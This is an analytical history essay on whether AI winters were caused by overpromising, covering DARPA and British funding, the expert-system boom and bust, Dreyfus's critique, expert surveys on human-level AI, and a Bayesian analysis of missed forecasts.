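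DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to test the systems. James and Janet Baker, two Carnegie Mellon students from the first programme, had used statistics to work out which words were likely to follow one another. They later founded Dragon Systems, which began selling dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997. So if Roberts reported him correctly, Pierce was wrong about what was possible.

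### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh's main evidence against a winter in the 1970s is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the share of its members who belonged to SIGART rose from roughly one in forty to one in eleven.

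These figures are good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but weak evidence about funding. SIGART members paid a subscription and received a bulletin, but they did not need a research grant or even a job in AI. If total spending on AI had stayed the same from 1973 to 1978, spending per member would have fallen by almost two thirds. People also join a field for reasons that have little to do with its current budget, such as an enthusiastic teacher or a course they took a few years earlier.

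Some of the growth also came from the expansion of computer science. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase about the same size as SIGART's. AI may have attracted only its usual share of a much larger number of students, but that would still mean the field was not in decline.

Haigh also uses Google's count of words in published books, in which "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. This is weaker evidence, because the count includes books that attack AI as well as books that praise it.

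Nils Nilsson dates AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975, a year after the first winter is usually said to have started. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report "caused difficulties for basic AI research", but he thinks the promise of important applications kept overall funding up, with money from both industry and government. This is consistent with what happened at DARPA, where funding for applied research rose as funding for basic research fell.

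Haigh suggests that many people remember the 1970s as a winter because DARPA's changes most affected the famous laboratories, whose researchers were the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. This is plausible, though Haigh's figures can't confirm it. They do show that interest in the field did not fall, so the decade lacked one of the two things that define an AI winter. Funding for basic research tightened at a few American laboratories, and funding was also short in Britain for some years, but the field as a whole kept growing.

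### The expert-system boom

When DARPA's money for SRI's robot project ran out, Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved into expert systems. In 1983 he co-founded a company to build them. He recalled that new ones seemed to appear "one a week" at the time. Haigh tells his story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

An expert system consisted mainly of a set of rules and an inference engine, a program that applied the rules to a particular case. A rule might be that if an order includes a disk drive but no cable for it, the system should add the cable. People called knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote rules from the answers and ran the system on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built an expert system called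 Mycin to diagnose blood infections, then removed the medical rules to leave a "shell" that other people could fill with rules about a different subject.

Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a skilled professional. The favourite example of the method's success was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders for computers into complete lists of parts, and its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1988 DEC was using 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

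Governments joined in, largely because of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project included an effort to let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a large public programme in response, warning that Japan could overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He had a financial interest in the outcome, since he co-founded three companies.

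DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The plan included three demonstrations: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Haigh writes that the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. This was a method claim, and DARPA had promised Congress direct military applications based on it.

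Federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council notes that budget categories for such programmes are somewhat arbitrary, but differences in categorisation alone do not explain an increase of this size.

### The warning of 1984

The 1984 panel on the danger of an "AI winter" took place while the boom was still growing, at a conference that Haigh says was starting to feel like a trade show. Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen in the next five years. In his scenario, Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive themselves, the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would get funding for anything connected with AI, so researchers would rename their projects.

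McDermott called this scenario unlikely, but said researchers should prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, had expressed a similar fear to Fortune in 1982. He said researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce, and he worried that romantic expectations would lead to great disappointment, "as happened before".

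McDermott and Winston both worked in AI and warned about overpromising before the crash. Their warnings are better evidence that overpromising caused it than anything written afterward, because people who look back at a failure can always find an exaggerated claim to blame. But the warnings don't prove that exaggeration was the cause, and one of the markets that collapsed did so mostly for another reason.

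### Why the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 mainly because cheaper computers caught up, and broken promises had little to do with it. Wikipedia's article on AI winters values the industry that disappeared at half a billion dollars. Lisp, the programming language John McCarthy invented for AI, ran slowly on ordinary computers of the time, so several companies sold expensive computers with processors designed for it. Then general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so quickly that customers could run the same AI programs on them for less money.

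Many expert systems, by contrast, disappointed their buyers. Companies had bought the software to reduce their dependence on scarce experts, then had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after its systems and their rules. Few companies could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. McCarthy also complained that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

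Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people considered impractical, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. The comparison suggests that extravagant claims don't ruin a technology if customers find it useful enough. Expert systems suffered because the product fell short of the claims, especially the claim that a few hundred rules could replace a professional.

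Even so, many companies kept their expert systems. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 were in use, in a North American market worth about $250 million a year. The council considers the episode "a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology", and suggests that the word "expert" was part of the problem. Some users began to say "knowledge-based systems" instead, to describe the technology rather than the goal.

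Strategic Computing had both technical and political problems. Its contractors struggled to meet the major projects' milestones, and at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the programme's self-driving vehicle. Federal budget cuts added to the programme's problems. DARPA's leaders then moved its computing research towards very fast numerical machines, for uses such as weather modelling. But the programme's work on speech had gone well, and Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles, which DARPA had also funded, became a foundation for later vehicles.

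Total federal spending on AI was about 7% higher in 1988 than in 1987, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. So the winter began in the commercial market while total federal support was still growing. DARPA's new priorities would have taken time to affect the totals, since existing contracts had to end first.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a talk on the field's history, Haigh writes that everything in McDermott's scenario had happened by 1989. This goes too far, because Japan's government did not leave computing and some start-ups survived, including Gensym, which built a substantial business on an expert-system product. But McDermott was right about the vehicle, the loss of corporate interest and the change of names. Researchers working on programs that learn from data increasingly called their subject machine learning or pattern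 recognition.

The renaming makes the length of the winter hard to measure. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Some of that fall must reflect the renaming, because research on learning continued under the new labels. Haigh also warns that the decline may not have extended beyond the United States and Britain. In South Korea, for example, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

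### What had people promised in the 1980s?

Muehlhauser's collection of published forecasts is some evidence for his view that the promises of the 1980s mostly concerned commercial expert systems. It contains only three predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, which has little to do with expert systems.

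The small number of forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser warns that the collection may be heavily biased, because the people who assembled it belonged to a particular social circle and probably gathered the forecasts that were easy for them to find. A search of business magazines or grant proposals might have found more forecasts.

But the magazine articles he quotes support him. Fortune's 1982 article opened with the question of whether AI was about to break through to "genuine intelligence", but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering and added that they had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, remembered thinking at the time that broad AI might be many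 years away, while systems that captured an expert's decisions seemed close.

Some people had broader ambitions. Japan's planners spoke of intelligent computers. Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, began a project called Cyc to give a computer the everyday knowledge people take for granted. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write this knowledge down, after which the machine could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. If he had been right, Cyc would have gone a long way towards human-level AI. An American industrial consortium paid for the project as part of the response to Japan.

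Cyc did not achieve this, but it survived the winter. It moved in 1994 to a private company that was still developing and licensing it decades later. The project whose aims were closest to human-level AI therefore outlasted most of the start-ups that had sold expert systems for narrow tasks. This is only one case, and Cyc had an unusually patient sponsor, but its survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crash was a punishment for promising human-level AI too soon.

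Muehlhauser is probably right. Companies had paid for software that was supposed to save money on experts, and many stopped paying when it didn't. DARPA had funded work on a self-driving vehicle and ended the funding when existing methods proved inadequate. The claims that failed were commercial promises and claims about methods, with deadlines of a few years.

The overpromising explanation is therefore strongest for expert systems and Strategic Computing, and much weaker for the cuts of the 1970s.

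| Decline | Proposed causes | Evidence that overpromising caused it |
|---|---|---|
| British AI research after 1973 | The Lighthill report; the cost of computers; disputes at Edinburgh | Weak to moderate: Lighthill cited failed forecasts, but his case hardly depended on them |
| Basic AI research at DARPA, 1970s | The Mansfield Amendment and its after-effects; a shrinking agency budget; Heilmeier's demand for measurable results | Weak: Heilmeier complained mostly of vague plans |
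| Robot research at SRI, 1970s | DARPA's move towards military applications; possibly the Lighthill report | Weak: the sponsor had changed what it wanted |
| DARPA's speech programme, about 1976 | Disputed tests; a sponsor that had hoped for more; Heilmeier's cuts | Moderate for disappointed hopes, weak for a broken promise: Harpy probably met its target |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | Cheaper general-purpose workstations | Weak |
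| Expert systems, late 1980s | High maintenance costs; brittle rules; a shortage of specialists | Strong, for claims about the method and its commercial value |
| Strategic Computing, 1987 to 1988 | Missed milestones; federal budget cuts; a new interest in numerical computing | Fairly strong, for claims about what existing methods could soon do |

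## Did missed dates make human-level AI seem impossible?

When the machines that Simon and Minsky had forecast did not appear, people who had believed the forecasts could decide that human-level AI was impossible, expect it much later, or simply stop talking about it. Most of the evidence from the 1970s and 1980s is that researchers said nothing about it, which they might have done whether they thought it impossible or just a long way off. This evidence doesn't show that people came to think human-level AI impossible, as the popular account of its lost credibility suggests.

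### A quieter field

Muehlhauser found, mainly from histories of AI, that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. In one of these histories, Daniel Crevier writes that older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". When funding returned in the early 1980s, some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. This is fairly direct evidence that the failed forecasts made researchers more careful about dates.

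Other researchers lost their optimism because of how the programs performed. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, found it in "explosive growth" and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. The chess deadline had passed seven years earlier and had not discouraged him. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks.

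Nils Nilsson wrote in 1995 that AI had turned during the 1970s from general problem-solving systems to expert programs, partly because building general systems was "very hard". Ten years later he urged his colleagues to take up the larger goal again, in an article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*

Researchers also had a mathematical reason for caution. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that when they applied the new theory of computational complexity to their work, they found that many of the main problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or worse. No known method solves such problems without the work growing explosively in the hardest cases. A researcher who learned this in the 1970s had good reason to expect slow progress, even without having heard of Simon's forecasts.

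The count of published forecasts is a poor measure of silence, although it also shows a gap, with only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, assembled the collection of 65 forecasts. Of these, 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, including a co-founder of MIRI, and another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Almost two thirds of the collection therefore comes from sources that did not exist in the 1970s, and the gap might not be there if somebody had interviewed 23 researchers in 1980.

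Muehlhauser also found several forecasts that the collection had missed. In one from 1977, John McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "five to 500 years". In 1963 he had reportedly hoped to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If both reports are right, McCarthy responded to the failure by giving up on dates, but he still expected such a machine.

### Respectability and the name "artificial intelligence"

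Researchers worried about how they looked to outsiders. McDermott (1976) wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that AI has "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He added that many critics thought the field had crossed the border. Researchers were very defensive about this charge in public, but privately proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas.

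McDermott wrote "always", so he was not describing a recent fall that the missed dates could explain, even though the remark comes from the middle of the supposed winter. According to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post about the article, his concern was instead that AI could stay credible only if researchers stopped repeating mistakes caused by sloppy thinking. One of his examples was the habit of naming part of a program UNDERSTAND and then treating the name as evidence of what the program did.

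John Markoff wrote in The New York Times in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". His article, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*, is the best-known press report of this, but he did not say how many people avoided the term. The only relevant figures are counts of words in books, which can't distinguish researchers who kept working on AI under another name from those who changed subjects.

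Haigh's history of the 1980s in Communications of the ACM shows that people had other reasons to choose a different name. Promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial brand than artificial intelligence, years before the crash. Researchers who trained neural networks could hardly call their work AI, because the leading AI textbooks had defined the field in a way that excluded it. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed their approach in two sentences.

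A new name did not offer much protection either, as mentions of expert systems in books fell even faster than mentions of AI. Researchers who avoided the AI label for fear that sponsors would think them unrealistic may well have believed that human-level AI was possible. Their avoidance is good evidence of what they thought their audience believed, but not of what they believed themselves.

### Critics who did not need a missed date

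Some people did argue in print that machines could never match the mind, but the best known of them began doing so before the main deadlines passed. The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI in 1961, when Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast still had six years to run. One of his arguments used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, roughly, any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that can't be proved from those rules. Taube thought this was incompatible with machine intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a fuller version of the argument the same year.

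Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so Taube needed to explain why a machine couldn't be. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because the words of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition, but he gave little reason for this. He then seemed to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play checkers. These arguments are weak for reasons unrelated to timing, and Taube would have had the same case if nobody had ever given a date.

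### Dreyfus's case against the programs of the 1960s

Hubert Dreyfus had a much better case, and he did use missed dates. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), his paper for the RAND Corporation, collected forecasts that had already failed. In 1957, Edwin Reifler had said that a machine able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus also reported that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

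He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers had an early success with an easy version of the task, made optimistic claims and then stalled. Pattern recognition, his fourth area, had been difficult from the start, and he thought progress in the other three depended on it. He wrote that the slowdown and the failed predictions "suggest the boundary may be near". His belief that AI was close to its limit therefore depended partly on the record, although his explanation of why there should be a limit did not.

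#### What people do that programs did not

Dreyfus's explanation began with how people play chess. A player asked to think aloud said he noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then started to work through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he could hardly have checked every piece against every possible defender. Dreyfus thought a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook. He called this "fringe consciousness" and compared it to the way we notice a clock's ticking only when it stops.

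He thought programs also lacked people's ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and to use a word without first settling everything it might mean.

His best example of why this matters is a bet on a horse race. A program can consider the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the outcome may depend on something less obvious, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. Because the list of facts that might matter is endless, a program can't examine them all, and if it ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

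A second program could choose the relevant facts for the first, but it would also need a way to decide what was relevant, which might require a third program, and so on. Language presents a similar difficulty. The meaning of each word depends on the words around it, so a computer that has to fix every meaning exactly can't fix any one of them before the others.

Dreyfus therefore expected computers to do well at rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as checkers and elementary logic. He expected limited progress in chess and go. He considered everyday activities, such as understanding natural language or recognising distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for digital computers.

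#### From "this method fails" to "computers cannot"

Midway through the report, Dreyfus conceded that the brain obeys the laws of physics, that equations can describe it, and that a digital computer could in principle solve them. He dismissed this as hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take too long. He also admitted that he could not say how closely clever rules of thumb might approximate what people do. So far he had argued only that the current method was failing and that one alternative was impractical.

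A few pages later he wrote that the attempt to handle everyday problems with digital computers "seems to reach its absolute limit", because "the computer cannot be given the information it is to process". In a footnote he said that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers".

To reach that conclusion, he had to assume that a digital computer can use only information that someone has already divided into separate, unambiguous facts. This was a reasonable description of most programs in 1965, and Bar-Hillel had made much the same assumption about translation. But a digital computer can also run a network of simulated neurons that adjusts itself to examples, without anyone having to list the facts. The conclusion also conflicts with his concession that a digital computer can in principle simulate a brain. If it can, then being digital is not an absolute barrier to anything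 the brain does.

The comparison to alchemy in Dreyfus's title is more accurate than the footnote. Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold by chemical means, but Dreyfus noted that "three hundred years later we did get gold from lead", after people had given up alchemy and learned to work at the level of the atomic nucleus. The alchemists' goal was possible but their method was wrong, and on this analogy the same was true of the founders of AI. Dreyfus quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This fairly describes a modern neural network, though Dreyfus didn't expect such a system to run on a digital computer.

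#### The book of 1972

In the expanded version, *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) plainly conceded that he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. He wanted to know whether anyone could do it with a digital computer. He now gave much more weight to the body, arguing that having one lets us perform tasks beyond "any heuristically programmed robot". The phrase still combines a specific method, heuristic programming, with a sweeping "any".

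Anthony Oettinger, who had served on ALPAC, observed in the preface that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers" rather than a normal part of solving hard problems. Slow progress alone could not settle this disagreement, because both sides expected it. Oettinger thought that later evidence might confirm or refute either position.

Some readers ignored the distinction between a machine and a digital computer. Crossman's review, in *The Kiss and the Promise*, praises Dreyfus's arguments against the notion that "a machine (digital computer)" can behave in a way that approximates human intelligence. Dreyfus himself was sometimes more careful. His later article *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* called it "not in principle impossible" for computers to speak our language, but doubted that the techniques of the time would get there. In 1988, *Making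 a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, contrasted two old visions of what computers could do, and its title presents modelling the brain as a live alternative.

#### How his argument has aged

Neural networks have since succeeded in most of the areas where Dreyfus found stagnation. In his lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* (2024), Wollowski says that systems based on them outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. This is somewhat generous about translation, where the result still depends on the languages, but it is broadly right. He also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays go, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions. Dreyfus had insisted that good players rely on something similar.

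He was therefore largely right about the method but wrong about the computer and about chess, where Deep Blue won mainly by the kind of search he thought would soon reach its limit.

### How AI researchers answered him

The most detailed reply came from Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT. He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that AI has a limit in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert (1968) answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that the existence of a limit has no bearing on research unless somebody can say where it is.

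Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm would work. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in order, a computer can look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the item and repeat, which takes about 20 steps for a million entries. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering that a computer a million times larger might do better.

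Papert was less convincing on whether the field had stagnated. He said that programs were steadily improving, and reported with some pleasure that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. But one win over an amateur is weak evidence about translation or everyday reasoning, where Dreyfus's doubts were strongest. Papert also dismissed Dreyfus's philosophical sources as irrelevant to engineering, although Dreyfus's description of human perception proved a useful guide to what the programs lacked.

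Muehlhauser finds that the AI community hardly responded to Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when it did. Papert wrote a long memo but marked it as a draft not for distribution. Neither Papert nor Dreyfus argued much about when human-level AI would arrive.

In 1969 Papert and Minsky published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to the textbook by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser cites, money for neural-network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing". The proofs did not apply to more complex networks, so people who abandoned the whole approach concluded far too much from them. A mathematical result, rather than a missed deadline, had made a correct idea look hopeless.

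### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve themselves is a useful test because he gave several dates for such machines and all were wrong. The argument, from his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, does not depend on a date. An ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, which could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

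A critic can accept the definition and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, or might need experiments that take years however clever the designer is. Neither objection depends on when the machine arrives.

For a long time, few academics took up the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time, and that most later discussion took place outside universities. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience in 1993, and futurists discussed it through the 1990s and 2000s on the mailing lists that Muehlhauser describes. Chalmers's paper and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it a larger academic readership.

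Chalmers suspected that the "highly speculative flavor" of the idea had put academics off. He did not blame Good's dates, and the timing makes them an unlikely cause. Good said in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive before 2000, so academics who ignored him in the 1970s could not have known he was wrong. His last range of dates ended in 2004, and interest in the argument grew over the next decade. Vinge had also made a new forecast in 1993, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

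### Did researchers still think it possible?

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus claimed that Lighthill's conclusion agreed with his own. He also quoted a remark from the Wall Street Journal of 28 June 1973, the month of Lighthill's televised debate, that "some of us" saw no principle that would prevent machines "from becoming more intelligent than man". So at least a few people were still willing to defend the founders' largest claim in a national newspaper five and a half years after the chess deadline.

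Surveys of researchers would be much better evidence, but Muehlhauser knows of none on this question between 1972 and 2005, when the idea of human-level AI supposedly lost its credibility. Later surveys mostly show that experts thought it possible, with one striking exception.

In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. This is the best evidence that many people close to the field thought the goal impossible. But because the question asked about "every aspect", someone who thinks a machine will never feel grief could answer "never" and still expect machines to do all intellectual work. The organisers did not ask for reasons, so the poll is not evidence that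 Simon's or Minsky's missed dates led to these answers.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of this, or answered "never". Of the 170 respondents, 28 said the chance would never reach 90%, but only two said it would never reach 10%. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The sample probably leaned towards believers in human-level AI, because some invitees had attended conferences on general AI and fewer than a third of all invitees replied.

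Katja Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by surveying researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 the combined answers of 352 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that date moved to 2047. The results leave little doubt that mainstream researchers now think human-level AI is possible. But machines were improving quickly by then, so the answers are weak evidence of what researchers believed in 1980.

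In 2016 a panel of prominent researchers, reporting for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly taken the view that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He suspected that they did so partly to avoid worrying about losing control of such machines, and partly because researchers tend to defend AI together when they feel that outsiders are attacking it. He did not list the missed dates of the 1960s as a reason, and disappointment would be an odd explanation for the period he was describing, when progress was rapid.

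### What would count as proof?

To show that missed dates made people think human-level AI was impossible, a historian would need to find people who had thought it possible, changed their minds after a deadline passed, and gave the missed deadline as a reason. Private letters or reviews of grant applications might contain such cases. A survey repeated between 1965 and 1980 that asked when human-level AI would arrive, with "never" as a possible answer, would have been better evidence.

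None of the people in this history decided that human-level AI was impossible because predicted dates had passed. Taube rejected machine intelligence six years before the first famous deadline. Dreyfus cited failed forecasts, but his reasons for expecting a limit came from philosophy and psychology. McCarthy's own hopes had failed, but he kept working towards the goal for decades, and in 2006 he said the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". The closest parallel is the public's belief after 1966 that machine translation was hopeless, but that belief followed an official report that had mostly considered costs.

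There is a stronger case that missed dates made researchers stop giving dates. Crevier's older researchers apparently learned from their failed schedule, and Muehlhauser agrees that this was part of the reason for the silence. It is hard to say how large a part, because the forecasts failed when the problems turned out to be harder than the founders had thought, and researchers discovered this in their own programs around the time the deadlines passed. Someone like Hillis would probably have become more cautious even if Simon and Minsky had never given a date.

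## How much should a missed date count, and how much does it?

A person who expected machines to match the human mind by 1970, and saw that they did not, had some reason to doubt that they ever would. The strength of that reason depends on how sure the person had been about the date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief after an observation, can quantify this.

### The arithmetic of a missed date

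Let p be the probability, before the date, that a certain machine is possible. Let F be the probability that it arrives by the date if it is possible. The machine may be possible and arrive in time, which has probability pF. It may be possible but late, which has probability p(1 − F), or it may be impossible, which has probability 1 − p. When the date passes without the machine, only lateness and impossibility remain. Together they had a probability of 1 − pF, so the probability that the machine is possible is now

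p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

A person might think the machine is 80% likely to be possible and, if it is possible, 90% likely to arrive by the date. Out of 1,000 worlds that match his beliefs, the machine is possible in 800 and arrives in time in 720. If the date passes without the machine, he must be in one of the 80 worlds where it is late or the 200 where it is impossible. His probability that the machine is possible should fall from 0.8 to 80/280, or about 0.29.

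Few computer scientists were that sure of a date. In the 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. That share is a reasonable stand-in for the probability that someone who trusted the group as a whole would have assigned, though it is not itself a probability. If F is 0.27, a belief of 0.8 falls only to 0.74. Another 32% had said 20 to 50 years, so by 2022 the dates given by 59% had passed. With F at 0.59, the initial belief of 0.8 would still be 0.62.

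The same rule is simpler in odds, because a missed date multiplies the odds that the machine is possible by 1 − F, whatever the odds were before. Suppose someone in 1960 put the odds that human-level AI was possible at 4 to 1, and thought that, if possible, it had a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any given decade. Each decade without it multiplies those odds by 0.9. After six decades, the odds are a little over 2 to 1, a probability of 0.68. Sixty years without the machine are therefore weak evidence against its possibility for someone who never expected it soon.

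F is the listener's estimate, not the speaker's, so the missed dates should have shaken the enthusiasts' confidence most. Licklider, who thought that fifteen years might be "10 or 500", had almost nothing to revise in 1980.

The formula also assumes that the machine's absence is the only new evidence, but people could also watch the programs. Chess programs kept improving after November 1967, which was a reason to raise the estimate for chess. Researchers also learned how badly their methods coped with larger problems, so they had reason to expect a longer wait.

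### When the timing model is in doubt

Most people who give a date are not sure how likely it is to be met. They rely on a model of how the research will go, such as the idea that methods that work on small problems will soon work on large ones. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two such models, a confident one in which F is 0.9 and a cautious one in which F is 0.1.

The machine is again possible in 800 of the 1,000 worlds, now with 400 under each model. It arrives in time in 360 of the worlds under the confident model and 40 of those under the cautious one. A missed date rules out these 400 worlds, leaving 40 under the confident model, 360 under the cautious model, and the 200 where the machine is impossible. The machine is possible in 400 of the remaining 600 worlds, so belief in its possibility falls from 0.8 to 0.67. But the chance that the confident model is right, if the machine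 is possible, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 (40 in 400).

The model therefore takes most of the blame, much as McCarthy had blamed the failed forecasts on overrated methods.

A believer can abuse this defence by blaming the model every time and choosing a later date, but each miss should still lower his belief. If our listener at 0.67 adopts a new model with an F of 0.5 and that date passes too, his belief should fall to 0.5, and after another such miss to 0.33. He can protect his belief only by choosing a very small F for each new date, which means he is no longer claiming that the machine is near.

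### Taking an expert's word for it

Most people in 1960 had no estimate of their own and relied on what Simon or Minsky told them. For them, a missed date was also evidence about whether the speaker knew what he was talking about.

Suppose a listener thinks human-level AI is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and a speaker tells him it is possible. A reliable speaker would be right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would be guessing, so right 50% of the time. If the listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the speaker is reliable, the probability of hearing "possible" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if human-level AI is possible, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 if it is not. Since he began with even odds, his belief that it is possible rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

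If his trust drops to 20%, the same calculation gives 0.58. At zero trust it gives 0.5, his belief before anybody spoke. Losing trust moves a listener back towards his starting belief but never past it. For his view of the speaker alone to lower his belief further, he would have to think the speaker is wrong more often than chance.

The missed date can still lower a listener's belief directly. Suppose he has lost all trust and is back at 0.5, but had his own reasons to think that, if the claim was true, there was a 27% chance of the machine arriving by the date. His belief should then fall further, to 0.42, because the machine did not arrive.

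How quickly trust in a speaker should drop depends on how much their accuracy about dates reveals about their judgment in general. If speakers are exactly as reliable about dates as about possibilities, a reliable speaker misses 10% of the time and a guesser misses half the time. One miss then lowers the probability that the speaker is reliable from 70% to 32%, and belief in the possibility from 78% to 63%. A second miss lowers these to 9% and 53%.

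These falls in credibility are probably too large, because it is easier to judge whether a machine can do something than when it will. Simon and Newell were right about what machines could do in chess, as was Dostert in translation, but their dates were wrong. A missed date is therefore mainly a reason to ignore the speaker's next date.

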